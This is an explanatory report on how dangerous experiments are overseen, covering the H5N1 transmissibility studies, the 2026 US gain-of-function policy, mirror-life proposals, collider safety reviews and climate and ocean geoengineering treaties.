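In 2011 a dispute arose over dangerous H5N1 influenza research that was on no oversight body's list. H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spreads between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects, which aimed to find out whether the virus could become a pandemic threat naturally.

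Local biosafety committees had checked the containment, but no national or international body had asked beforehand whether anyone should do the work. That question came up when the teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked an advisory board on biosecurity to review the papers, and in December 2011 the board recommended, but could not require, that the journals leave out the details of the methods. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted a year.

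The WHO called a meeting in Geneva in February 2012. The 22 participants, many of them influenza researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. After seeing revised manuscripts, the American board changed its mind and also supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

Meanwhile the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*, under European Union rules meant to stop the spread of weapons technology. He applied under protest and got the licence in April. Both papers were out by the end of June. A Dutch court later agreed with the government, but an appeal court set that ruling aside without settling whether export law covers a scientific article.

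None of the international instruments gave anyone authority over the experiments. The Biological Weapons Convention did not forbid them because their purpose was peaceful. No virus left the laboratory and no one fell ill, so neither the Cartagena Protocol's rules on release nor the International Health Regulations applied. The WHO could only host a meeting. The United States could have withheld funding, but it had already spent the money. Only the Dutch used a legal power to delay either paper, and to do so they had to treat a manuscript as an export.

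The changes that followed were mostly national. In March 2012 the United States began requiring reviews of certain experiments with 15 listed agents and toxins. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, it paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review system, but other countries were not required to take similar steps.

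### Rules on gain-of-function research

The H5N1 projects are the best-known examples of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an infectious agent more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. They do this to anticipate how a virus may evolve and to prepare vaccines. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work of this kind until the government had a new policy. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the order led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

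The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To meet the definition, a project must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent easier to transmit, defeating a vaccine or bringing back an extinct agent. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for instance by overwhelming hospitals. If a project might meet the definition, a new independent board must review it and confirm that it does not before it can receive funding.

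The policy replaces an approach based on lists of agents with one based on risk, so a scientist can no longer escape review by choosing an unlisted virus. Lists would have missed the surprising mousepox experiment, since a mouse virus appeared on no list of human dangers. The policy would probably not have stopped the experiment at the start either, because it defines "potential" to exclude outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. But it might have stopped it partway through, because researchers must stop immediately and report within 24 hours once they see that their work may meet the definition. If they fail to notice, they can lose federal funding for up to five years.

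Excluding highly unlikely outcomes makes sense for ordinary accidents, since otherwise almost every microbiology project would need a review. It makes less sense for global catastrophes. A pandemic with a one-in-a-thousand chance is highly unlikely, but few people would want a laboratory to take that risk.

#### Who the policy leaves out

The ban applies only to federal funding, so a company that pays for its own experiments may continue. The policy states that stopping everyone would require Congress to act. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must report dangerous projects they fund from other sources, so officials will learn of some privately funded work. Purely computational design of organisms mostly falls outside the policy.

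The policy bars federal funding for research in "countries of concern" and requires other foreign laboratories to meet American oversight standards if they want grants. Because the United States pays for so much of the world's biomedical research, these conditions may do more to standardise laboratory safety than the WHO's guidance does, but they have no effect on laboratories that don't need American money.

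Agencies had 90 days to set up the review board and 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in place until the agencies have issued the guidance and have a working review process. Separately, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending NIH's biosafety rules, which cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, to work with all biohazards.

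Canada and China regulate private laboratories, which the American policy does not cover. Canada licenses laboratories that handle dangerous human pathogens, whoever pays for the work. China's biosecurity law, in force since 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or registration for the riskier kinds.

#### What scientists object to

*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) expects the broad categories to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's strategy chief, would rather spend money on safe facilities and training than risk banning research that helps detect and treat disease. The Huxiu article quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert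 at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, has long called for tighter control of this research, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as a defense of his own field. He thinks the wording is so vague that officials could be too lax or too strict. For example, a footnote directs reviewers to weigh medical benefits against possible harm without indicating how much benefit would be enough. The suspension of tuberculosis projects supports his point, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so the projects were unlikely to cause a sudden global disaster.

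### Mirror life, a hazard that does not exist yet

The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror organism would reverse both. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce such an organism, because every molecule would have to flip at once, but a laboratory might. Nobody has made one, and the WHO estimates that the ability to do so is at least a decade away.

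Mirror bacteria would be dangerous because living things recognise each other by the shape of their molecules. Immune systems, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, evolved to deal with ordinary bacteria. They might fail to recognise or attack a mirror bacterium, which could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. Most antibiotics would not work against it. Even if doctors developed drugs for people in time, nobody could treat every wild species.

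In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries set out these risks in *Science*. The group included Nobel laureates, as Chemistry World noted, and Kate Adamala, a biologist who had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. They concluded that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. They did not accept engineered safeguards as a reason to go ahead.

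Suppose that a private company succeeds anyway. Its legal position would depend on what it did with the organism:

| Instrument | Kept in a sealed laboratory for research | Sent abroad for release | Made as a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Lawful | Lawful if the purpose is peaceful | Banned |
| Resolution 1540 | Government should secure it against theft | Government should control the export | Government must make it a crime |
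| Cartagena Protocol | General duty of safe handling; no international review | Importing country must consent, if it counts as a modified organism | Not written for this case |
| WHO guidance | Voluntary review | Voluntary review | Advice on preventing misuse |
| US policy of 2026 | No federal money | No federal money | No federal money; other laws ban it |

The first column is the worrying one, because a single leak could be irreversible. Reporting outbreaks would not help much, because the IHR can only work if someone notices that people are falling ill from something unusual. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that existing public health tools might not detect a mirror organism.

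#### Calls for limits

The board wants governments to create a global forum that would agree on "red lines" and strengthen monitoring well before mirror life becomes feasible. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further in 2025, recommending a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Neither body can impose its recommendations. A footnote in the American policy classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for federal money. The article on Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against creating mirror organisms.

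The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) would be a natural home for an agreement. *Regulation of Synthetic Biology* (Keiper and Atanassova, 2020) calls it the primary international forum on regulating the field. Keiper and Atanassova both worked for the chemical company BASF. In 2014 the CBD's members urged each other to take a precautionary approach to organisms from synthetic biology, which in principle would include mirror organisms. In the CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026), a draft decision from August 2026, the whole paragraph that would renew that call is in square brackets, which means negotiators have not agreed on the text. They had not even settled whether to "urge" governments to be careful or only "remind" them. None of the draft's operative paragraphs mentions mirror life.

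The expert group that advises the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) on synthetic biology met for four days in May and chose five priority areas, one of which was artificial cells and synthetic genomes. It ran out of time after discussing only AI and computational biology, so it did not reach artificial cells and synthetic genomes, according to the CBD's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026). In October, the conference in Yerevan adopted a decision on synthetic biology, according to the CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

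#### How early should a ban begin?

Few scientists defend making a mirror bacterium, and most of the disagreement is about the steps before it. Mirror molecules are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the WHO says that they are not a focus of concern. Some scientists oppose building a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins inside a cell. It could make long mirror proteins much more easily than present methods do, which is why chemists who work on mirror molecules want it and why others fear it.

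Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that critics should not confuse this chemistry with building organisms, which he considers a distant prospect. He fears that restrictions would stop useful research to prevent something that may never be possible. Other sceptics doubt that mirror bacteria could find enough food in nature, where most nutrients have the wrong handedness. The paper in *Science* had already answered that objection by pointing out that some nutrients have no handedness.

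Banning only mirror organisms would sacrifice very little. The WHO sees few benefits in them beyond satisfying curiosity, and expects chemists to be able to make enough mirror molecules for medicine without them. A ban on mirror ribosomes is harder to decide. It would give governments more warning, because someone who already has a mirror ribosome has completed one of the hardest steps, but it would also take a tool away from chemists who don't intend to make anything alive. Governments could instead require chemists to declare such work, though at present no international body would receive the declarations.

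## Who checks whether a physics experiment could destroy the Earth?

Physics has even less outside review than biology. The nuclear test ban's sensors can detect an explosion, but no international body assesses beforehand whether an experiment might destroy the planet. The laboratories that wanted to run the experiments have assessed the risk themselves or chosen the physicists who did. Physicists overwhelmingly agree with the conclusion that the risk from particle colliders is negligible. The arguments for it are good, but the review process had serious weaknesses.

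### The bomb and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, travelled east to discuss this with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. They agreed that they would need experiments to be sure. Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, thought a runaway reaction very unlikely, and according to Nautilus he said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute." But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by the time the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

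Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the best-known version of the calculation in 1946, a year after the test. A fire keeps going only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. In air hot enough for fusion, electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because the air is transparent to them. The three physicists had no measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses, so they deliberately overestimated it. Even then, the air lost energy faster than fusion produced it at every temperature they considered.

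They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It fell at higher temperatures, so they warned that far bigger bombs would leave less margin, and they recommended more research. The government kept their paper secret until 1979.

In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the results mattered. Nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 paper had assumed, so the margin of safety was wider than the paper had calculated. The bomb's builders had been right about the risk, but they tested the bomb before anyone had taken these measurements, and wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from objecting.

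### A one-page report in Berkeley

Civilian physicists also dealt with such a question in private. In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, Kapusta (2008) recalls being a graduate student in Berkeley in 1975, when the Berkeley laboratory was starting up the Bevalac. This accelerator smashed atomic nuclei into each other. Two theorists had speculated that squeezed nuclear matter might settle into a new, denser form. If that form was more stable than ordinary matter, a lump of it might sink to the centre of the Earth and absorb the planet within seconds.

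A committee met in private to decide whether to go ahead. It reported to one of its own members, a senior manager of the laboratory's nuclear science division. Its one-page report was dated May 1979. By then the Bevalac had been colliding light nuclei for about five years, and collisions of heavier nuclei, which worried people more, were about two years away. According to Kapusta, no one seriously believed that a disaster could happen. Few physicists saw the report, and when Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff found no record of it.

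### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

The public debate began in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Readers of *Scientific American* wrote to ask whether it might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that RHIC could not make black holes but might conceivably make something called a strangelet, though he said a strangelet disaster was also "not plausible". He was trying to calm readers' fears, but the law professor Eric Johnson notes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that he seems to have set off a new one. Reporters were soon asking about strangelets, and Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on every disaster scenario.

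Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks, which are heavier. Nobody has seen one. Known particles with strange quarks decay within about a billionth of a second, but some theorists have suggested that a large enough lump might be more stable than ordinary matter.

The danger would come from a stable strangelet with a negative electric charge, which would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. That would make the strangelet positive, but it could then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus. According to the astronomer Martin Rees, if nothing stopped this process, the Earth would end up as an extremely dense ball about a hundred metres across.

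Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the report by Brookhaven's four physicists, listed what would have to be true for this to happen:

- Strange matter is stable in large amounts.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm.
- A collision between heavy nuclei can produce such a lump.
- The stable form has a negative charge.

The panel thought each of these unlikely. A positive strangelet would be harmless because electrons would surround it, as they do an ordinary nucleus, and keep other nuclei away. The collision is also unlikely to produce a strangelet, because it reaches temperatures of more than a trillion degrees and a strangelet would fall apart at a small fraction of that.

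A black hole forms when enough mass or energy is packed into a small enough space. In Einstein's theory, gravity between colliding particles is much too weak to form one. But in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was then building near Geneva, might produce tiny black holes if space has extra dimensions that make gravity stronger at very short distances. Such a black hole should vanish almost instantly by giving off particles, called Hawking radiation. No experiment has directly confirmed that this happens, so some people asked what would happen if the black hole lasted and began to absorb the Earth.

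Vacuum decay is a concern because empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If so, a sufficiently violent collision might tip a tiny region into the lower state. That region would become the all-destroying bubble mentioned earlier, expanding at the speed of light.

### The cosmic-ray argument

The main evidence against all three comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Earth constantly. Some of them carry far more energy than any collider can provide. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's last safety report before the machine started, set out the argument roughly as follows:

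1. The LHC was designed to collide protons head-on with a combined energy of 14 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary one needs about 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts to match this, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward.
2. About 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> cosmic rays with at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, which makes more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> collisions so far.
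3. The LHC's two main detectors were each expecting about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions over their planned lifetimes. Cosmic rays have therefore already subjected the Earth to the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.
4. The Sun's surface is some 10,000 times larger, so the Sun has been through about a billion.
5. The Earth and the Sun are still here, so collisions of this kind do not destroy planets or stars.

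The argument needs little more than this for vacuum decay, because a bubble would expand wherever it formed and however fast the debris was moving. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10<sup>47</sup> collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions. Dividing the second number by the first gives a chance of no more than 2 in 10<sup>36</sup> that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

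The Earth's survival may not show that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed. Every observer will find that their planet has survived, even in a universe where most planets don't. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that we may just have been lucky. This problem is most serious for vacuum decay, which would leave no survivors to record it. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom offered a way around it. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that natural disasters of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years.

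#### Why slow particles need a separate argument

Anything heavy that a collider creates may be almost at rest, because the two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel. The Earth's gravity could then trap it. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps flying forward at nearly the speed of light and might cross the Earth in a twentieth of a second and escape into space. The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions therefore shows that fast-moving products are harmless, but not that slow ones are.

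*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) closes most of this gap for black holes with an argument based on electric charge. Colliding quarks usually have a net charge, so most black holes they produced would start out charged. A charged black hole would slow down as it passed through matter, and the Earth or the Sun would stop it. If such black holes were stable and dangerous, the Earth and the Sun would have accumulated many of them long ago.

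That leaves black holes that are both stable and neutral. This combination is odd because a black hole would lose its charge through the same physics that produces Hawking radiation, and Hawking radiation would have to fail for the black hole to be stable. Giddings and Mangano examined the case anyway, using white dwarfs and neutron stars. These remains of dead stars are so dense that even a neutral black hole moving at nearly the speed of light would stop inside one. It would then grow much faster than it could inside the Earth.

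How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from the stronger form that extra dimensions allow to its ordinary form. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to do any harm before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes produced by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, but astronomers can see such stars that are more than a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so at any distance that would put the Earth in danger, those old stars would already have been destroyed. Wherever the physics was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

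Dead stars also help with the problem of luck. People could watch a distant white dwarf explode and survive, so observers would not necessarily find these stars intact.

### The RHIC figures

Brookhaven's reviewers used the Moon to assess the risk from strangelets. The Moon has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei from space have been hitting the iron in its soil for about five billion years. If those collisions could make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would probably be a small ball of strange matter by now.

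How far this limits the risk depends on which collisions count as similar to RHIC's. The table gives the limits from the revised report by Jaffe and colleagues for RHIC's planned ten years of operation.

| Collisions on the Moon | Highest possible chance of a disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
| Very heavy nuclei such as gold hitting iron, at that lower energy | 2 in a million |
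| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei such as gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | No limit |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true chance could be zero. The limits get weaker further down the table because heavy, fast cosmic rays are rare, so the Moon provides less evidence about them. The reviewers relied most on the first row because they considered iron a reasonable substitute for gold, and theory suggests that strangelets are easier to make at lower energies. They conceded that the Moon provides no useful evidence under exactly RHIC's conditions and the worst assumptions about how fast the strangelets move, because fast strangelets would break up in the lunar soil before they could do any damage.

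In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), the CERN physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz tried to avoid the problem of speed by considering collisions between cosmic rays in space, which can produce slow particles. Slow strangelets would drift into the gas clouds from which stars form, and the new stars would later explode. Astronomers see few such explosions, so the risk at RHIC is at most 1 in 500 million per year.

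But the CERN team assumed that a strangelet would last until a star formed. One that survived for only a second could still start absorbing matter at RHIC, whereas in space it would decay long before reaching a star. Jaffe and colleagues thought this unlikely but admitted that, under worst-case assumptions, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

#### How critics changed the report

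The first version of Brookhaven's report, from 1999, had a weaker limit for iron collisions at RHIC's energy. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, gives this limit as 1 in 10,000, which the reviewers called "a comfortable margin of error". Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected that no sane person would find such a limit comforting when the Earth was at stake. The revised version, published in 2000, changed the limit to 1 in 100,000 and dropped the word "comfortable". The reviewers now said they would not try to decide how much risk was acceptable.

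Kent also found a mistake in the CERN paper, which concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". A risk limit of 1 in 500 million per year does not support this conclusion, because if the risk were that high, RHIC would more likely than not destroy the Earth within that time.

Neither mistake means that RHIC was dangerous, because the case for its safety never depended mainly on the Moon. Jaffe and colleagues also estimated how often particles from a collision would clump together into a small negative strangelet. Even on generous assumptions, they expected this in one in about 10<sup>46</sup> collisions, which puts the chance over RHIC's planned lifetime at about 2 in 10<sup>35</sup>. RHIC's data later supported this reasoning. Ellis and colleagues report that the mix of particles it produced closely matched the furnace model, in which strangelets would almost always melt.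 They expected LHC collisions to be at least as hot and to have a lower density of the protons and neutrons that a strangelet needs, so the LHC should be even less likely to make one.

Physicists consider the risk negligible because a strangelet disaster would require several well-supported theories to be wrong at the same time, and a black hole disaster would require basic quantum theory to be wrong. A black hole disaster would also leave the survival of dense stars unexplained.

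RHIC and the LHC have run for years without incident, which is evidence against a fast disaster but little evidence against a slow one. Johnson points out that a strangelet could grow inside the Earth for years or centuries before anyone noticed.

### Who the reviewers were

The judge Richard Posner noted that every member of Brookhaven's panel either planned to work on RHIC or wanted its results for his own research. While the panel was still at work, Robert Jaffe called the safety question absurd in an interview. He said the director had to take it seriously because ignoring it would damage the laboratory's reputation.

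CERN's management commissioned two reviews of the LHC. A panel that Ellis and colleagues describe as independent experts wrote the first in 2003. The members of the 2008 review had closer ties to CERN. The report's title page lists four of the five in CERN's theory division and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow, although Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, writes that all five came from the division. One of the CERN members, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the paper on black holes that the review relied on. His co-author, Steven Giddings, expected to take up a visiting position at CERN. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council then reviewed and endorsed the report.

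In 2010 John Ellis told *Physics World* that there was no scientific motivation for such reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion". Johnson sees this as a sign that the reviewers had decided on the answer in advance. Ellis may only have meant that the cosmic-ray argument had already settled the question, but the remark is still awkward coming from a safety reviewer. He added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid.

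Johnson's better argument comes from the history of the black hole question. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, and two years later theorists showed that the LHC might. CERN's 2003 report relied on Hawking radiation, but in 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it. In 2008 CERN turned to evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars. Johnson overstates the change by saying that CERN had stopped relying on Hawking radiation by then. Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate and used the stars as a backup argument. Replacing a weaker argument with a stronger one is normal in science, but outsiders should worry that the physicists sounded just as confident when their argument was weaker.

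#### Calogero's two teams

Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who had led the Pugwash disarmament conferences, thought the chance of a strangelet disaster was "tiny". But he complained in 2000 that the scientists involved seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. He proposed two groups of experts, a blue team that would assess the risk as objectively as it could and a red team that would make a genuine effort to prove the experiment was dangerous.

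Appointing a red team, which the LHC reviews did not have, would change reviewers' incentives. Members of an ordinary panel gain little by finding a flaw, and doing so may delay a colleague's life's work. A red team's job is to find flaws, so its members would have failed if they overlooked one.

#### Can anyone else do the job?

Defenders of self-review usually argue that only insiders understand the physics. Johnson accepts that disinterested experts are scarce. According to CERN, half of the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and most of the others know people who do. A panel of lawyers or civil servants could not check how fast a black hole would grow in a neutron star.

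But Kent found the mistakes in the RHIC papers without serving on either team, and anyone used to working with probabilities could have seen that a yearly risk adds up over 500 million years. The argument about black holes depends at least as much on astronomy as on particle physics, and an expert on white dwarfs may have no stake in the LHC. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, challenged the argument in 2008, and Johnson says Giddings and Mangano answered some of Plaga's points but not all. Laboratories could find competent outsiders in neighbouring fields.

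The LHC's early accidents also show that a close community can miss something simple. In 2007 one of the collider's magnet units broke apart in a test because of a design error that four engineering reviews had missed. The following year a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units and released six tons of helium into the tunnel. These engineering failures threatened the machine, not the planet, so they don't weaken the cosmic-ray argument. But they suggest that a laboratory should not rely too much on how many times its own people have checked something.

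### Could a court stop an experiment?

Johnson argues that US law mostly leaves government agencies to decide whether their own experiments are safe. Brookhaven belongs to the Department of Energy, which inherited the right to regulate itself from the agency that took over the Manhattan Project. Proposals in the 1990s to put the department's laboratories under outside regulators, especially the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, stalled.

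Courts can't easily intervene either. People can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it. One law lets them claim compensation for injuries, but it excludes agencies' discretionary decisions and applies only after the harm has happened, when there may be nobody left to compensate. Another law, the Administrative Procedure Act, mainly deals with how agencies make rules and decide cases. Johnson thinks its general provisions could support a lawsuit over a dangerous experiment, but a judge who would rather avoid the subject can easily do so.

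He finds the contrast with ordinary regulation striking. American agencies often act against a pollutant or food additive when it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Brookhaven's reviewers were at first comfortable with an upper limit a hundred times higher on the chance of killing everyone. The comparison is a little unfair, because this was only the strongest limit they could derive from the Moon's survival, and they believed the actual risk was far lower. But they had offered the figure to reassure the public.

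Walter Wagner, one of the readers who had written to *Scientific American*, sued to stop RHIC in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. Neither case led a court to examine whether the risk was acceptable. In 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued the Department of Energy in Hawaii to halt American work on the LHC until its safety had been reviewed again. The judge dismissed the case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, that September because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the LHC's cost, too little for the environmental law the two men relied on to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It reasoned that the American government did not control CERN, so even if the LHC destroyed the Earth, the lack of an American environmental study would not have been the cause.

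Legal challenges in Europe were also unsuccessful. The LHC crosses the border between Switzerland and France. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation, and its agreements with both countries give it immunity from their courts unless it waives that immunity. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the LHC from starting. A complaint to Germany's constitutional court failed too.

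Johnson wants judges to examine such experiments without their usual deference to agencies. Judges could not redo the physics, so he suggests that they reason qualitatively instead of trying to calculate the risk. A judge could notice, for example, that a laboratory chose its own reviewers or that its safety argument keeps changing. But judges would still have to decide which experts to believe, and lawsuits could delay a lot of harmless research. His proposal also works best for national laboratories and would do little about CERN, which runs the world's most powerful collider.

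### Upgrades and bigger machines

A safety review covers a particular machine and a particular amount of use. Brookhaven's reviewers assumed ten years of gold collisions. The laboratory then ran RHIC for longer, added copper and uranium nuclei, and upgraded it to produce many times more collisions than the original design allowed. According to Johnson, there had been no new safety assessment as of 2016. The limits in the 2000 report rise in proportion to the number of collisions, so ten times as many collisions would turn a limit of 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 10,000. This makes little difference to anyone who trusts the theory, but the laboratory could easily have recalculated and published the figures.

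CERN has proposed a Future Circular Collider, which in its later stage would collide protons at roughly six or seven times the LHC's energy. Cosmic rays reach still higher energies, so the basic argument would carry over, but with a smaller margin. The energy a cosmic ray needs to match a collider rises with the square of the collider's energy. Cosmic rays that match the new collider would therefore need about 36 to 50 times the energy of those that match the LHC, and they are far rarer. Someone would have to redo the count of cosmic-ray collisions, and probably the calculations for white dwarfs and neutron stars as well. No treaty requires CERN to commission that work or to let anyone else choose who does it.

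## Which rules apply to experiments on the climate, the oceans and samples from space?

Experiments on the climate and the oceans take place outdoors, so whatever researchers release can drift into other countries. Rocks from Mars would go into a sealed laboratory, but any living organisms in them could also spread around the world if they escaped. Governments have agreed on international rules for both kinds of research. The rules for Martian samples require far more caution, although nobody knows whether anything lives on Mars.

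### How a climate experiment could do harm

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale. Solar geoengineering would do this by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In its most studied form, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spread reflective particles about 20 kilometres up. Volcanoes do something similar. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the Earth cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

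Other methods would remove carbon dioxide from the air. In ocean fertilisation, a ship spreads iron over water that has too little of it. Plankton then multiply and absorb carbon, and some of that carbon sinks when they die.

At full scale, solar geoengineering could shift the monsoon rains that water much of the world's food. If it offset decades of warming and then stopped suddenly, much of that warming would return within years. A small trial could not have either effect. It would take 15 billion balloons, each carrying a kilogram of sulphur dioxide, to match the amount released by the eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

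But small trials can't show how the climate would respond. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that ordinary weather would hide the effect of anything much smaller than full-scale use. If they are right, an experiment large enough to show the climate's response would be almost the same as using the technology. A rule that permits research and forbids use would therefore need to limit the size of experiments.

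### What the treaties cover

Governments negotiated the 1976 convention on environmental modification (ENMOD) after the United States had seeded clouds to wash out supply routes during the Vietnam War. It applies to any technique that changes the Earth's dynamics, composition or structure by deliberately manipulating natural processes. ICRC (2026), a Red Cross factsheet, lists hurricanes, tidal waves and changes in climate among the possible results of such techniques. Releasing aerosols into the stratosphere would clearly fit the convention's definition.

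However, ENMOD's members promise only to avoid "military or any other hostile use" of these techniques against one another. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, lists 78 members. The treaty expressly does not restrict peaceful use, and according to ECOLEX's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, members agree to help each other exchange information about it. A government that ruined its neighbours' harvests while sincerely trying to cool the planet would not violate ENMOD.

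#### The biodiversity decision

In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted a decision that campaigners call a moratorium. It asks governments to prevent climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks have been properly considered. CBD's *Climate Change and Biodiversity* exempts small studies "in a controlled setting" if researchers need the data and have thoroughly assessed the environmental effects beforehand. The decision does not specify how small a study must be, or whether the open air can count as a controlled setting.

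This text is weaker than the word "moratorium" suggests, because it invites governments to consider it as guidance. A later decision, reproduced in CBD's *Climate-related geoengineering*, notes that "very few Parties" had described any measures taken in response. In 2024 the members reaffirmed the 2010 text and urged governments to implement it, according to ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering. The United States has never joined the CBD.

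#### The dumping treaties

The sea has more specific rules. The London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to replace it, regulate dumping at sea. Their members resolved in 2008 that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, according to *Marine geoengineering* by the IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts both treaties. A second resolution in 2010 added a procedure for deciding which projects qualify, but neither resolution is legally binding.

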